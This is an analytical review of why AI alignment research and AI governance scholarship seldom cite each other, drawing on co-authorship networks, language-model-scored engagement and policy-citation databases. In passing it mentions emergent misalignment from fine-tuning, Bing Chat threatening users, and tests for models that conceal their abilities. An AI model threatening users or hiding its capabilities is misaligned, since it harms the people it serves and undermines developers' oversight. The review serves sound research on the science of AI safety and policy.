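# Why technical AI alignment research and AI policy scholarship rarely cite each other, and what is lost

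## The two research communities and what a citation shows

Technical alignment research is work on methods for making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and for checking that they do. AI governance scholarship is research in law, political science, economics and policy studies on the rules and institutions that should steer AI. Both communities often study the same things, such as a dangerous capability, a test for it, or a developer's duty to run the test. Yet the available citation counts, most of which concern neighbouring fields, suggest that the two communities seldom cite each other. How much this matters depends on what a missing citation means and whether anything of practical importance was lost with it.

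### Alignment, governance and ethics

A typical alignment question of 2026 concerns fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning on narrow material can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why the damage is so uneven across questions. They fine-tuned models under different learning schedules, scored the answers, and compared the models' activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes a prompt) before and after. The activations from before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned the later answers would be.

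Work of this kind appears at machine-learning conferences and as preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. The references in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), on the same effect, include a paper from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a workshop paper and several preprints. Much of the research comes from companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) divides credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By that count, the AI companies it covers produced about 255 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, out of 1,272 on generative AI. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and gave policy and governance a low priority throughout.

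Governance scholars instead ask whether a person can find out that a public agency used AI in a decision, challenge the decision, and see it corrected. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) examines this question in North Carolina, using interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, before and after its 2026 AI roadmap, and a provision-by-provision reading of 49 governance documents from 19 states. Duties to make the use of AI visible are in force for North Carolina's own systems. Agencies have a duty to give notice, but individuals cannot invoke it as a right, and the provisions on challenge and correction that deal specifically with AI are only advisory. Other governance work is comparative. Schwab, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, used a common codebook for the laws of all twenty jurisdictions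 and had outside reviewers check the findings for individual ones.

Governance scholarship appears in law and policy journals, working papers and outlets such as Lawfare, a site for legal commentary. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites work from all of these. It also cites the International AI Safety Report and the paper "AI alignment at your discretion", so some citations do cross between the two communities. Governance scholars now also post preprints on arXiv, the server that alignment researchers use. The communities therefore differ more in their questions and methods than in where they publish.

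The label "AI safety" makes the two sides hard to count separately. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a discipline that includes theoretical work on alignment, technical work on the robustness and inner workings of models, and, increasingly, governance proposals. A count of safety papers may therefore include some by governance scholars.

AI ethics research is a third community, concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI, and it overlaps with the other two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that safety and ethics researchers both study how to elicit human values and build them into AI systems, and how to explain a model's decisions. Ethics researchers also write about governance topics such as liability, auditing and how to hold someone accountable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini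 observe that people in AI safety often treat such topics as marginal to their field, or outside it. They think this is a mistake because work on bias and work on catastrophe both aim to reduce harm from AI.

Most measurements use ethics research because it is easy to collect. Two conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), have published proceedings since 2018, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could take all 1,775 papers from them. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, so they had to assemble 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Governance scholarship would be harder still to collect because it is spread across journals, books and think-tank reports. The best-known figures therefore cover only safety and ethics, where most papers never refer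 to the other field. Computing societies run both FAccT and AIES, so the gap between alignment research and law journals may well be wider.

### What a missing citation can mean

A citation records that an author chose to name another work. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) describe its main purposes as signalling prior knowledge, adding credibility and protecting against plagiarism; its use as a measure of credit came later. The review *What do citation counts measure?*, which covers about 30 studies of citing behaviour up to mid-2005, discusses non-scientific reasons for citing as well as intellectual debts. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) preferred to count co-authorship, partly because they regard citations as noisy, imperfect signals of how researchers receive an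 idea.

The absence of a citation is harder still to interpret, because at least four different histories can lie behind it.

A citation may be missing because the author did not know the work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how researchers in one subfield "rediscover" concepts and tools from another without citing or learning from it. This wastes effort at best, and at worst the newcomers repeat mistakes that the earlier group had already found and corrected.

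An author may also omit a citation because they knew the work and judged it irrelevant. That judgement is often right, since a study of model activations does not need to cite a statute. It can also be a habit of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that disciplinary boundaries shape what colleagues expect a researcher to read and whom they regard as an expert. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "disengagement" to mean a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between safety and ethics, for instance by treating them as secondary to the technical work. But they also count a paper as disengaged if it never mentions the other field, whatever its author knew or thought, so their count cannot separate ignorance from a considered decision.

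An author may also use a work without giving credit. The sociologist Robert Merton called one form of this "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that nobody cites its source. To measure the effect, Meng and colleagues looked for phrases that point unmistakably to a founding paper and counted the articles that used the phrase without citing that paper. They found 343 physics topics with such phrases. In four that they examined closely, mentions without a citation made up between 35% and 66% of all the credit they could detect. The more often papers mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source. These physicists were mostly writing for readers who would recognise the allusion. A lawyer who meets an uncredited term from machine learning lacks that background and may be unable to find the limits its inventors set on it.

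Finally, the work may have arrived through an intermediary, such as a review, a textbook or a government report. For three of the four physics topics, around 60% of the uncredited mentions came in papers that cited another work that cited the founding paper. Cao, Zhang and colleagues, in *How Does Scientific Research Influence Policymaking?*, distinguish policies that cite a research article directly from policies that cite another policy that cited it, and found the indirect route far more common in documents about AI. An indirect link shows only that a chain of citations exists, and the official who wrote the later policy may have taken nothing from the original article.

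A citation count misses cases where researchers in one community use the other's work without crediting it, or use it through an intermediary. Low counts therefore tend to exaggerate how isolated two communities are, and nobody can tell from the counts by how much.

### Three ideas from the study of science

In 1979, Nathan Caplan described researchers and policymakers as two communities. As Cao and colleagues summarize his idea, scientists put conceptual understanding first, while policymakers want knowledge they can apply. This helps explain why a ministry can leave a sound finding unused. The idea only partly fits alignment and governance, because people in both fields are researchers who hope officials will listen to them.

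Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a natural history museum in Berkeley, California, where scientists depended on amateur collectors, hired field hands, a wealthy patron and university administrators. The work succeeded even though these people disagreed about its purpose. This was partly because of strict rules for collecting and labelling specimens, and partly because of what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects. These are things, such as a species or the map of California, that are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise. The term later became popular, but Star (2010), in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l’origine d’un concept*, wrote that much later work had concentrated on the flexible meaning and neglected the rest of the model, including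 the practical needs that give an object its structure. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) repeats this warning and applies the idea to regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision, with the AI system and the regulation as the boundary objects.

In 1997, the historian Peter Galison used the term "trading zones" to describe how different groups in physics work together. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have separate journals and conferences, and they may disagree about what an exchange between them means but still agree on how to conduct it. *Trading Zone* gives the example of the mass of the electron in the early twentieth century. Lorentz, Abraham, Poincaré and Einstein held incompatible theories of mass, but all four accepted that experiments on fast electrons could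 help decide between them. Groups that trade regularly may develop a simplified common language, much as traders develop a pidgin. Galison also argues that physics owes its strength to the division between these groups. If the same is true of AI, separate journals and sparse cross-citation are not a loss in themselves, as long as the two research communities still exchange the right things.

### Translation failures and when they matter

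A translation failure occurs when one community adopts a concept from the other without a condition that its use depends on, or fails to adopt a concept it needs. Suppose alignment researchers devise a refusal score, the share of dangerous requests that a model declines, and report that the score holds only for the language of the test. A regulator cites the paper correctly but leaves this condition out of its rule, which allows the sale of any model that scores 99%. A developer's model passes the test in English and is sold in Brazil, where it declines only 60% of the same requests in Portuguese. If the researchers had also published a cheap way to run the test in Portuguese and nobody at the regulator had heard of it, that would be the second kind of failure. Counting citations would not reveal the first kind here, because the regulator cited the paper correctly.

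Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, offer a related idea, the "counterfeit boundary object". This is a term that each group wrongly believes the other reads as it does, whereas users of a genuine boundary object know that their readings differ. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 professed love for a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft said long conversations could leave the model "confused", and it limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think this psychological word drew attention away from engineering remedies, such as software that detects when a model's outputs drift from their normal pattern. They concede that they cannot show a different word would have changed the decision.

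In the cases that follow, a failure counts as a loss with consequences, rather than just a misleading word, if it changed a rule, a budget, a decision about a model or someone's legal position. The invented refusal score meets this test, because the regulator permitted a sale that it would otherwise have stopped. Bing Chat does not, on the evidence available. The test is strict and will miss slower losses, such as research that nobody started because the people who needed it never met the people who could have done it.

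Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Network studies can show who writes with whom and which papers cite which. Policy citations can show what research a policy document cites, directly or through another document. Fieldwork, which includes interviews and observation, can show why people do or do not read work from the other community, a question Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expressly leave to anthropologists and sociologists. A traced case, which follows one concept from its origin to its use, can show what was lost along the way and who bore the consequences. But researchers usually choose cases that are already famous, and are unlikely to study an obscure rule based on a misread paper or a concept that passed between the communities intact and caused no trouble. Traced cases can therefore show that losses happen and how, but not how often.

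## What networks of papers and authors show

No published study appears to have counted how often alignment papers and governance papers cite each other. The closest studies measure links between AI safety and AI ethics, and the largest counts shared authorship instead of citations. Its main figures need some explanation before anyone applies them to governance.

### How the largest map sorts its papers

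Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (posted December 2025, published July 2026) covers 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. Four of the conferences are on machine learning and five are on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The dataset does not include journals, preprints or company reports.

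The researchers listed 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept every paper that matched at least one. They then used a language model to discard papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to classify each paper. They scored it by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by its total number of keyword matches. Papers with only safety keywords scored 1 and counted as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords scored 0 and counted as pure ethics, and everything in between counted as mixed. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

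The ethics list includes "AI governance" and "AI regulation", so a conference paper about regulating AI counts as ethics. The safety list ranges from specialised terms such as "reward hacking" to general ones such as "testing" and "validation". In a trial on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model removed many irrelevant papers but did not correct the safety or ethics scores of those that remained.

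### Homophily and what chance would produce

Roytburg and Miller used these papers to build a network that links two authors if they have written a paper together. They included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection, since the network was otherwise too sparse to analyse. They measured homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, at 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

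Some homophily would arise even if authors chose their colleagues at random. The network contains 1,233 pure safety authors (27.0%), 1,003 pure ethics authors (22.0%) and 2,328 mixed authors (51.0%). The probability that a random link joins two authors from the same group is the sum of the squared shares, 0.270² + 0.220² + 0.510², or about 38%. Without the mixed authors, the shares are 55.1% and 44.9%, and the probability is about 50%.

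Which baseline applies depends on which links the 83.1% covers. That figure is higher than the figure for either group alone because a link between a safety author and an ethics author lowers both groups' figures but enters the overall count only once.

The published percentages are enough to check this. If 73.5% of the links that involve a safety author stay within safety, there are 73.5/26.5 × 100, or 277, safety links for every 100 cross-links. The ethics figure likewise implies 214 ethics links. Links within a group then make up 491 of every 591 links, or 83.1%. The overall figure therefore comes from a network with two labels and no mixed category.

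An author whose papers all score 1 cannot share a paper with an author whose papers all score 0, so a network of strictly pure authors would contain no cross-links. Unless Roytburg and Miller used a looser definition of "pure" than the one they give, they must have placed mixed authors on one side or the other by a rule they do not state. Their description of the 83.1% as collaboration between people "exclusively focused" on one field is then too strong.

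Safety authors hold roughly 55% of the link ends and ethics authors 45%, so random pairing would put 51% of links within a group, compared with the observed 83.1%. On a scale from 0 (random mixing) to 1 (no cross-links), the network scores (83.1 − 50.6) / (100 − 50.6), or 0.66. That is substantial separation, though less than a reader would infer from 83.1% by assuming a baseline of zero.

Roytburg and Miller compared the network with two null models, which are randomised versions of it. For the first, they shuffled the labels among the authors but kept every link. For the second, they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of co-authors. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the observed homophily was well above the levels in both models.

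Neither null model accounts for a circularity in the labels. A paper's keywords help determine the score of everyone who wrote it, so the scoring itself makes co-authors resemble each other, and shuffling the labels removes this resemblance. Researchers in machine translation and image recognition would presumably also show high homophily if they were sorted by keyword. Comparing safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring topics at the same conferences would show whether they are unusually far apart, but Roytburg and Miller do not make this comparison.

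### Bridging authors and the claim of fragility

A second network links two papers when they share an author. Homophily is lower in this network, at 71.2%. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to bridging authors, who write one paper with safety colleagues and another with ethics colleagues, and so connect two otherwise separate groups of papers.

To test how much depends on such people, they deleted the authors with the most co-authors and measured homophily again. In the author network, it rose from 83.1% to 85.8% after 100 deletions and to 90.7% after 400 (just under 9% of the authors), so the share of links between the fields fell by almost half. This is reasonable evidence that well-connected people account for a disproportionate share of direct collaboration between the fields.

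The claim that the connection is fragile rests on the share of shortest paths between safety and ethics authors that run through the best-connected 1% or 5% of authors. A shortest path is the smallest chain of co-authors that joins two people. Roytburg and Miller calculated this share, then recalculated it after deleting authors. The table shows their results alongside the null models.

| Authors removed | Top 1%, observed | Top 1%, shuffled labels | Top 1%, rewired links | Top 5%, observed | Top 5%, shuffled labels | Top 5%, rewired links |
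|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1%, some 46 people, carry 58.0% of the paths. With shuffled labels they would still carry 52.9%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors. Paths between two arbitrary groups of researchers would run through the same hubs. For the top 5% the excess over shuffled labels is less than two percentage points. (The abstract says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging links, but the table behind the figure concerns authors.)

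The results of deleting authors do not support the argument either. Roytburg and Miller's figures for the top 5% show connectivity decaying more slowly in the real network than in the null models, although they write that it decays far faster. After 200 deletions, the observed share had fallen by 37 points, compared with 39 points for shuffled labels and 59 for rewired links. The share of the top 1% drops to zero after 100 deletions, but it does so in both null models too, probably because the deletions had by then removed those authors.

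The share may also fall because paths now run through other authors, which would be a sign of resilience. A test of fragility would count how many safety and ethics authors remain connected at all after each deletion and compare that with the same count in the null models. The published tables do not give this count.

The results on distance are more persuasive, though modest. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, about a fifth fewer than the 21.5% expected if field labels were assigned at random. But pairs within the same field also fall short of 21.5%, averaging 19.3%, so roughly half of the shortfall is not specific to cross-field pairs. Ethics researchers are slightly less well connected to each other (15.0% of pairs within five steps) than to safety researchers. Within seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average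 within fields shrinks to one percentage point and is no longer significant.

Perhaps the most informative number is the 51.0% of repeat authors whose work is mixed, meaning that their papers, taken together, use the vocabulary of both fields, even though most individual papers fall on one side. This fits poorly with a picture of two closed communities joined by a few brokers. However, an author with ten papers on reward hacking needs only one on privacy to count as mixed, and every additional paper is another chance to match a word from the other list. Prolific authors, who also tend to have the most co-authors, are therefore more likely to count as bridges simply because they have written more papers.

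Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship captures active collaboration but misses how researchers influence each other through reading. They establish a clear tendency for people to write with others who work on similar topics, but not that exchange between safety and ethics would collapse if a few individuals left.

A smaller network study, covering only AI safety, shows that the result depends on how authors are grouped. Doctoral students in social science selected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. When they grouped the institutions by type, such as university or company, they found almost no tendency to collaborate within a type (0.087 on a scale where 1 is complete separation). Authors with more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of the network, but over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often lay on the shortest paths between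 others. The students chose the papers by hand from reading lists and searches, and asked readers to point out omissions, so the results are provisional. They do not cover ethics or governance, but they suggest that the type of employer is a weaker barrier within safety research than one might expect.

### How often papers refer to the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to measuring citation. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna read the papers in their collection of 3,555 and record whether each one refers to the other field at all. It also gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score reflects how directly the authors address the other field's positions, and the integration score reflects how far they combine the concepts, methods or problems of both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low on the two scores give four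 modes. The results leave out 19 papers that had no full text online.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

In compartmentalized coexistence, authors present the concerns of both fields side by side without addressing the disagreements between them. In critical bridging, they work through the disagreements and look for a joint approach. In radical confrontation, they reject the other field's outlook, for instance by arguing that worries about future catastrophe obscure the harm that existing systems already do.

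Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total, but this includes papers that cite the other field only in passing, which score 2 for engagement. A quarter of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field at least once, usually superficially. When ethics researchers do engage, they are more often confrontational, with 1.48% of ethics papers classed as confrontational compared with 0.34% of safety papers.

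To check the classifier, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes and 100 drawn at random from the disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The initial figures indicate moderate agreement at best. They are a fairer guide to the classifier's reliability than the revised ones, which are not an independent check because the human coders had by then seen the model's answers.

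The finding that most papers are disengaged would hold even if the model had made many errors, but the counts for the rarer modes might not. If the model had missed critical bridging in 2% of the papers it classified as disengaged, that would be 67 papers, more than the 59 it found, and the disengaged share would still be above 93%. The human check covered only about 3% of the disengaged papers, too few to rule out an error of that size.

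There is no baseline here either. Scores for another pair of related fields would indicate whether 95.4% is unusual.

The fields meet most directly on value alignment. About 31% of the few critical bridging papers deal with moral reasoning as a way of reducing risk, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers deals with robustness to attack, a topic of 20% of disengaged papers. So researchers who cross over discuss which values a system should serve and how to govern it, but not the engineering.

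One of the shared themes, public oversight, bears on governance and includes audits and incident reporting. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found it in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but in only one of the 21 from ethics. The numbers are small, but they give some reason to doubt that ethics research is the natural substitute for governance scholarship in a study of this kind.

### How little governance research the maps contain

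Conference papers are a poor place to look for governance scholarship. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten machine-learning, NLP and ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025. They defined safety more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller, leaving out general work on robustness and explainability, and found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about technical governance and policy. Another 183 papers, classed as ethics, were about governance and law.

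Together these make up 211 papers, or 0.3% of the collection. The classification assigns each paper one main subject based on its title and abstract, so it misses papers in which governance is a secondary theme. Even if the true number were several times higher, a network built from these conferences would show very little about how alignment and governance research connect.

Silva and Oduro also show that ethics researchers often publish where safety researchers do, but safety researchers rarely publish at ethics venues. Machine-learning and NLP conferences published 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics researchers' papers, while the three ethics conferences published only 63 safety papers. Although the two groups share conferences, only 8.8% of safety abstracts describe harm in the terms that ethics researchers use.

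Company laboratories give policy low priority and do little to fill the gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also includes a keyword search of generative AI papers for high-risk areas of use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Matching papers made up 4% of company output and 6% of university output. These percentages describe attention to the effects of AI in use, not to governance.

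In that search, the category closest to governance is disclosure, which includes audits, testing standards and the summary documents known as model cards. When credit is divided among institutions, the five companies account for the equivalent of seven such papers and the six universities for 15. Each figure is less than half a percent of that group's generative AI papers, so universities neglect the subject too. The counts exclude the safety documents that companies release with their models, where company researchers also write about standards and oversight.

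### What AI researchers cite from other disciplines

Other researchers have counted actual citations, but only those between AI or one of its branches and whole disciplines. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, traced references from 1950 onwards in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly publications. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while later ones cite mathematics and computer science most. Citations to AI from the social sciences did not keep pace with the growing number of AI papers.

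Frank and colleagues connect this with AI researchers increasingly publishing at specialised conferences instead of in journals, and with more of them working in industry. *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* reports that companies were overtaking universities as the hubs of AI research, and that social scientists are less likely to cite papers by industry authors. The data are older than today's language models and cover AI as a whole. If the pattern has lasted, though, it should affect alignment more than most branches of AI, because companies do so much of the alignment research.

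NLP shows a similar narrowing in more recent data. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 77,000 papers and 3.1 million of their citations. Its index of how diverse the cited fields were fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest value on record. Less than 8% of the citations went to linguistics, presumably the discipline NLP researchers need most.

Papers that borrow a political idea offer a closer parallel to alignment and governance. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examines what technical authors cite when they write about democratizing AI. Of 489 papers, 181 cited nothing from outside the technical disciplines and closely related fields, and another 88 cited only one work from outside them. Of the citations to political science and economics, 84.4% were for background. Nine papers drew on those disciplines for background,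 methods and results, and engaged seriously with democracy as a concept. A simple count of cross-disciplinary citations would greatly overstate how common this engagement was.

Citations can also be concentrated on a single work. Explainable AI is the study of how to make a model's decisions understandable to people, which has obvious legal uses. According to *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023), computer scientists in this area cite legal scholarship, but they cite one paper, "Accountable Algorithms", far more than any other legal work. In a network of disciplines, these citations would appear as a solid link between computer science and law, but they may represent many researchers who have each encountered the same legal argument.

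Part of the gap exists because AI policy research is so recent. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched for papers published between 1985 and 2019 and found no significant amount of AI policy research before 2018. Even then, they found too little to make ranking the journals worthwhile. Many of the founding papers of alignment research were published before 2018, so their lack of governance citations is not a sign of neglect, but timing does not explain the same lack in papers written in 2026.

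To count citations between alignment and governance directly, researchers would need a collection of governance scholarship from well beyond the conferences. They would have to estimate how many citations to expect given the size and age of the two literatures, and make the same estimate for another pair of fields. They would also have to read a sample of the citing passages to distinguish arguments that depend on the cited work from passing mentions in an introduction.

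## How policy documents cite AI research

A policy document might draw on both alignment and governance research even if the researchers never cite each other. Policy documents are texts by or for policymakers, such as government reports, strategies and think-tank papers. Several teams have counted the research that these documents cite. Their figures cover links between research and policy rather than links between alignment and governance, and most come from a single commercial database.

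### How Overton finds references

The London company Overton builds its database by crawling the websites of governments, intergovernmental bodies, think tanks and charities. According to *Characterising the policy landscape* (Adie, Hart and Shamash, 2026), a presentation by the company's staff, the database holds more than 21 million documents from over 2,600 sources, which cite about seven million scholarly books and articles. It includes parliamentary transcripts, legal documents and clinical guidelines as well as reports and white papers (Szomszor and Adie, *Overton*, 2022).

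Many policy documents have no proper bibliography, so Overton's software searches the whole text for references. *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* explains that the software divides each document into chunks, usually paragraphs, and scores each chunk for signs of a reference, such as italics, journal names or phrases like "et al." If the score is high enough, the software tries to extract the title, source and year, and searches for them in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and among Overton's own documents. It accepts only results that closely resemble the original paragraph.

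Stricter thresholds reduce wrong matches but make the software miss more genuine references. Overton would rather miss some references than accept wrong matches. It aims for at least 98% of matches to be correct and at least 80% of scholarly references to be found. It reports finding 95% or more for most English-language sources that cite journal articles.

Most policy documents cite no research. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025 and found scholarly references in 7.7% of them. The share varies greatly by publisher.

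| Publisher | Share of all documents | Share of its documents that cite research |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental bodies | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Other repositories and charities | 0.3% | 68.3% |

Intergovernmental bodies and think tanks publish 14% of the documents but about 45% of those that cite research. The figure for governments may be low partly because some of their documents, such as transcripts, rarely have references. Murat and colleagues suggest that officials may also consult evidence without citing it, and that the software handles some languages and citation styles badly. English-language documents make up 67.1% of the collection but supply 83.3% of its scholarly references.

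### What the database misses

The software can match a paper only if it has an entry in Crossref or Overton has separately indexed it as a policy document, for instance because a think tank wrote it. This can exclude preprints, blog posts and reports on company websites, where much alignment research first appears.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 comments on AI regulation that companies, universities, civil society groups and others sent to US agencies. The comments contained 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% of them to papers that were still preprints at the time. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. If policy documents cite preprints at a similar rate, software that relies on Crossref could miss much of the research they cite.

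Research can also reach policy through public comments. Counting citations in policy documents can miss this route, because an agency may learn of a paper from a comment and never cite it. Tran and colleagues found that, in comments of equal length, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. They did not measure whether these citations changed what the agencies did.

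Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, report that more and more publications cite arXiv preprints. They counted scholarly papers that matched the keywords "AI" and "policy", so the trend describes citations by academics rather than officials. They also mention that two US government documents, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the *AI Risk Management Framework*, cite preprints.

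Statutes are a more serious gap because they seldom cite research. A legislature can take a number or a definition from a paper without leaving a reference for the software to find. Murat and colleagues found that documents on legal topics were the least likely to cite scholarly work. Advice that a researcher gives a minister or a parliamentary committee in person may also leave no reference.

Counting references can also exaggerate the use of research. *From Evidence to Impact* compared the text of clinical diabetes guidelines with their reference lists. It found many "hidden citations", where a guideline credits research in its text without a formal reference, but also many "token citations", where the reference list includes a work that the text never credits. Diabetes guidelines differ greatly from AI strategies, but nothing about token citations seems specific to medicine.

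### Why most links are indirect

Cao and colleagues, who distinguish direct from indirect citation, also asked whether more than one path connects a policy document to an article. They call multiple paths "reinforcement" and regard them as a sign of stronger influence.

Suppose a paper describes a test for whether a model conceals its abilities. An intergovernmental body cites the paper in a report on AI risks, and a ministry later writes a national strategy. The strategy's link to the paper is direct if the ministry cites the paper itself and indirect if it cites only the report.

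| Works the strategy cites | Path to the paper | Type of link |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | strategy → paper | Direct |
| The paper and the report | strategy → paper, and strategy → report → paper | Direct, reinforced |
| The report | strategy → report → paper | Indirect |
| The report and another report that cites the paper | strategy → either report → paper | Indirect, reinforced |

Cao and colleagues applied this scheme to 9,963 policy documents related to AI and more than 1.6 million links between them and research articles. The two direct types made up 3.41% and 2.81% of the links, and the two indirect types made up 44.95% and 48.83%, or about 94% together. Roughly half of all links were reinforced.

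One citation to a report can link a policy document indirectly to every paper the report cites, so a high share of indirect links doesn't show that AI policymakers get almost all their science second-hand. Suppose a ministry's strategy cites 13 papers and one report, and the report cites 200 other papers. The strategy then has 13 direct links and 200 indirect ones. The indirect share is 93.9%, almost exactly what Cao and colleagues found across their whole collection. A single footnote created all 200 indirect links, and the official who wrote it may have wanted only one statistic from the report.

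The result would reverse if each of the 200 indirect links counted as 1/200, because they all came from one citation. The indirect share would then be 1/14, or about 7%. This is no better a measure of influence, since the official may have relied heavily on the report and hardly at all on the 13 papers. The share mostly reflects how long the reference lists are.

Some of those lists are very long. In the version of Overton that Szomszor and Adie analysed, 0.29% of the PDF files had 100 or more scholarly references, but these files contained 32% of all such references. Citing one of these files creates at least 100 indirect links. If the percentages that Cao and colleagues give apply to all 1.6 million links, the average AI policy document in their collection has about ten direct links and 150 indirect ones. Citing one or two long reports would be enough to explain the difference.

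Reinforcement has a similar weakness, because two reports on the same subject often cite the same well-known papers. A strategy that cites both reports then has reinforced links to those papers, even if nobody at the ministry has heard of them.

Comparisons between institutions are more informative than the overall share, although they too depend on how many long reports each institution cites. Cao and colleagues found that documents from the EU and intergovernmental bodies tended to cite research indirectly and by several paths, while those from some national governments, including Spain and Singapore, cited it more directly. Intergovernmental bodies were also prominent intermediaries. Documents that cited an article indirectly often came from the same region or type of institution as the intermediary document.

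An intermediary can also cause a translation failure. If the intergovernmental report in the example leaves out that the test works only on a certain kind of model, a ministry that reads only the report will not learn of this limit. A citation database would record the citation path correctly but would not show the omission.

### Whose work intergovernmental bodies cite

Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, traced who wrote the 230,737 papers that intergovernmental bodies cited between 2015 and 2023. These bodies had directly cited only 0.71% of all papers published since 2015, but 93.3% of papers were connected to their documents indirectly, through chains of citations from one paper to another. The similarity to the 94% from Cao and colleagues is a coincidence. In information science, 71.2% of papers were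 within three steps of an intergovernmental document, compared with 37.0% in physics.

Direct citations are a better guide, and they are concentrated among a small group of authors. Asatani and colleagues sorted the cited papers into 23 fields and divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. In climate modelling, the leading 258 people, or 0.62% of the field's cited authors, accounted for 30% of the cited papers. In data science and AI, the leading 3.5% of cited authors accounted for the same share.

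Influence on intergovernmental bodies is therefore less concentrated in AI than in climate science. The leading climate modellers also write papers together, while the leading authors in data science and AI form no comparable group. This could mean that newcomers get officials' attention more easily in AI, or equally that officials do not yet know whom to ask.

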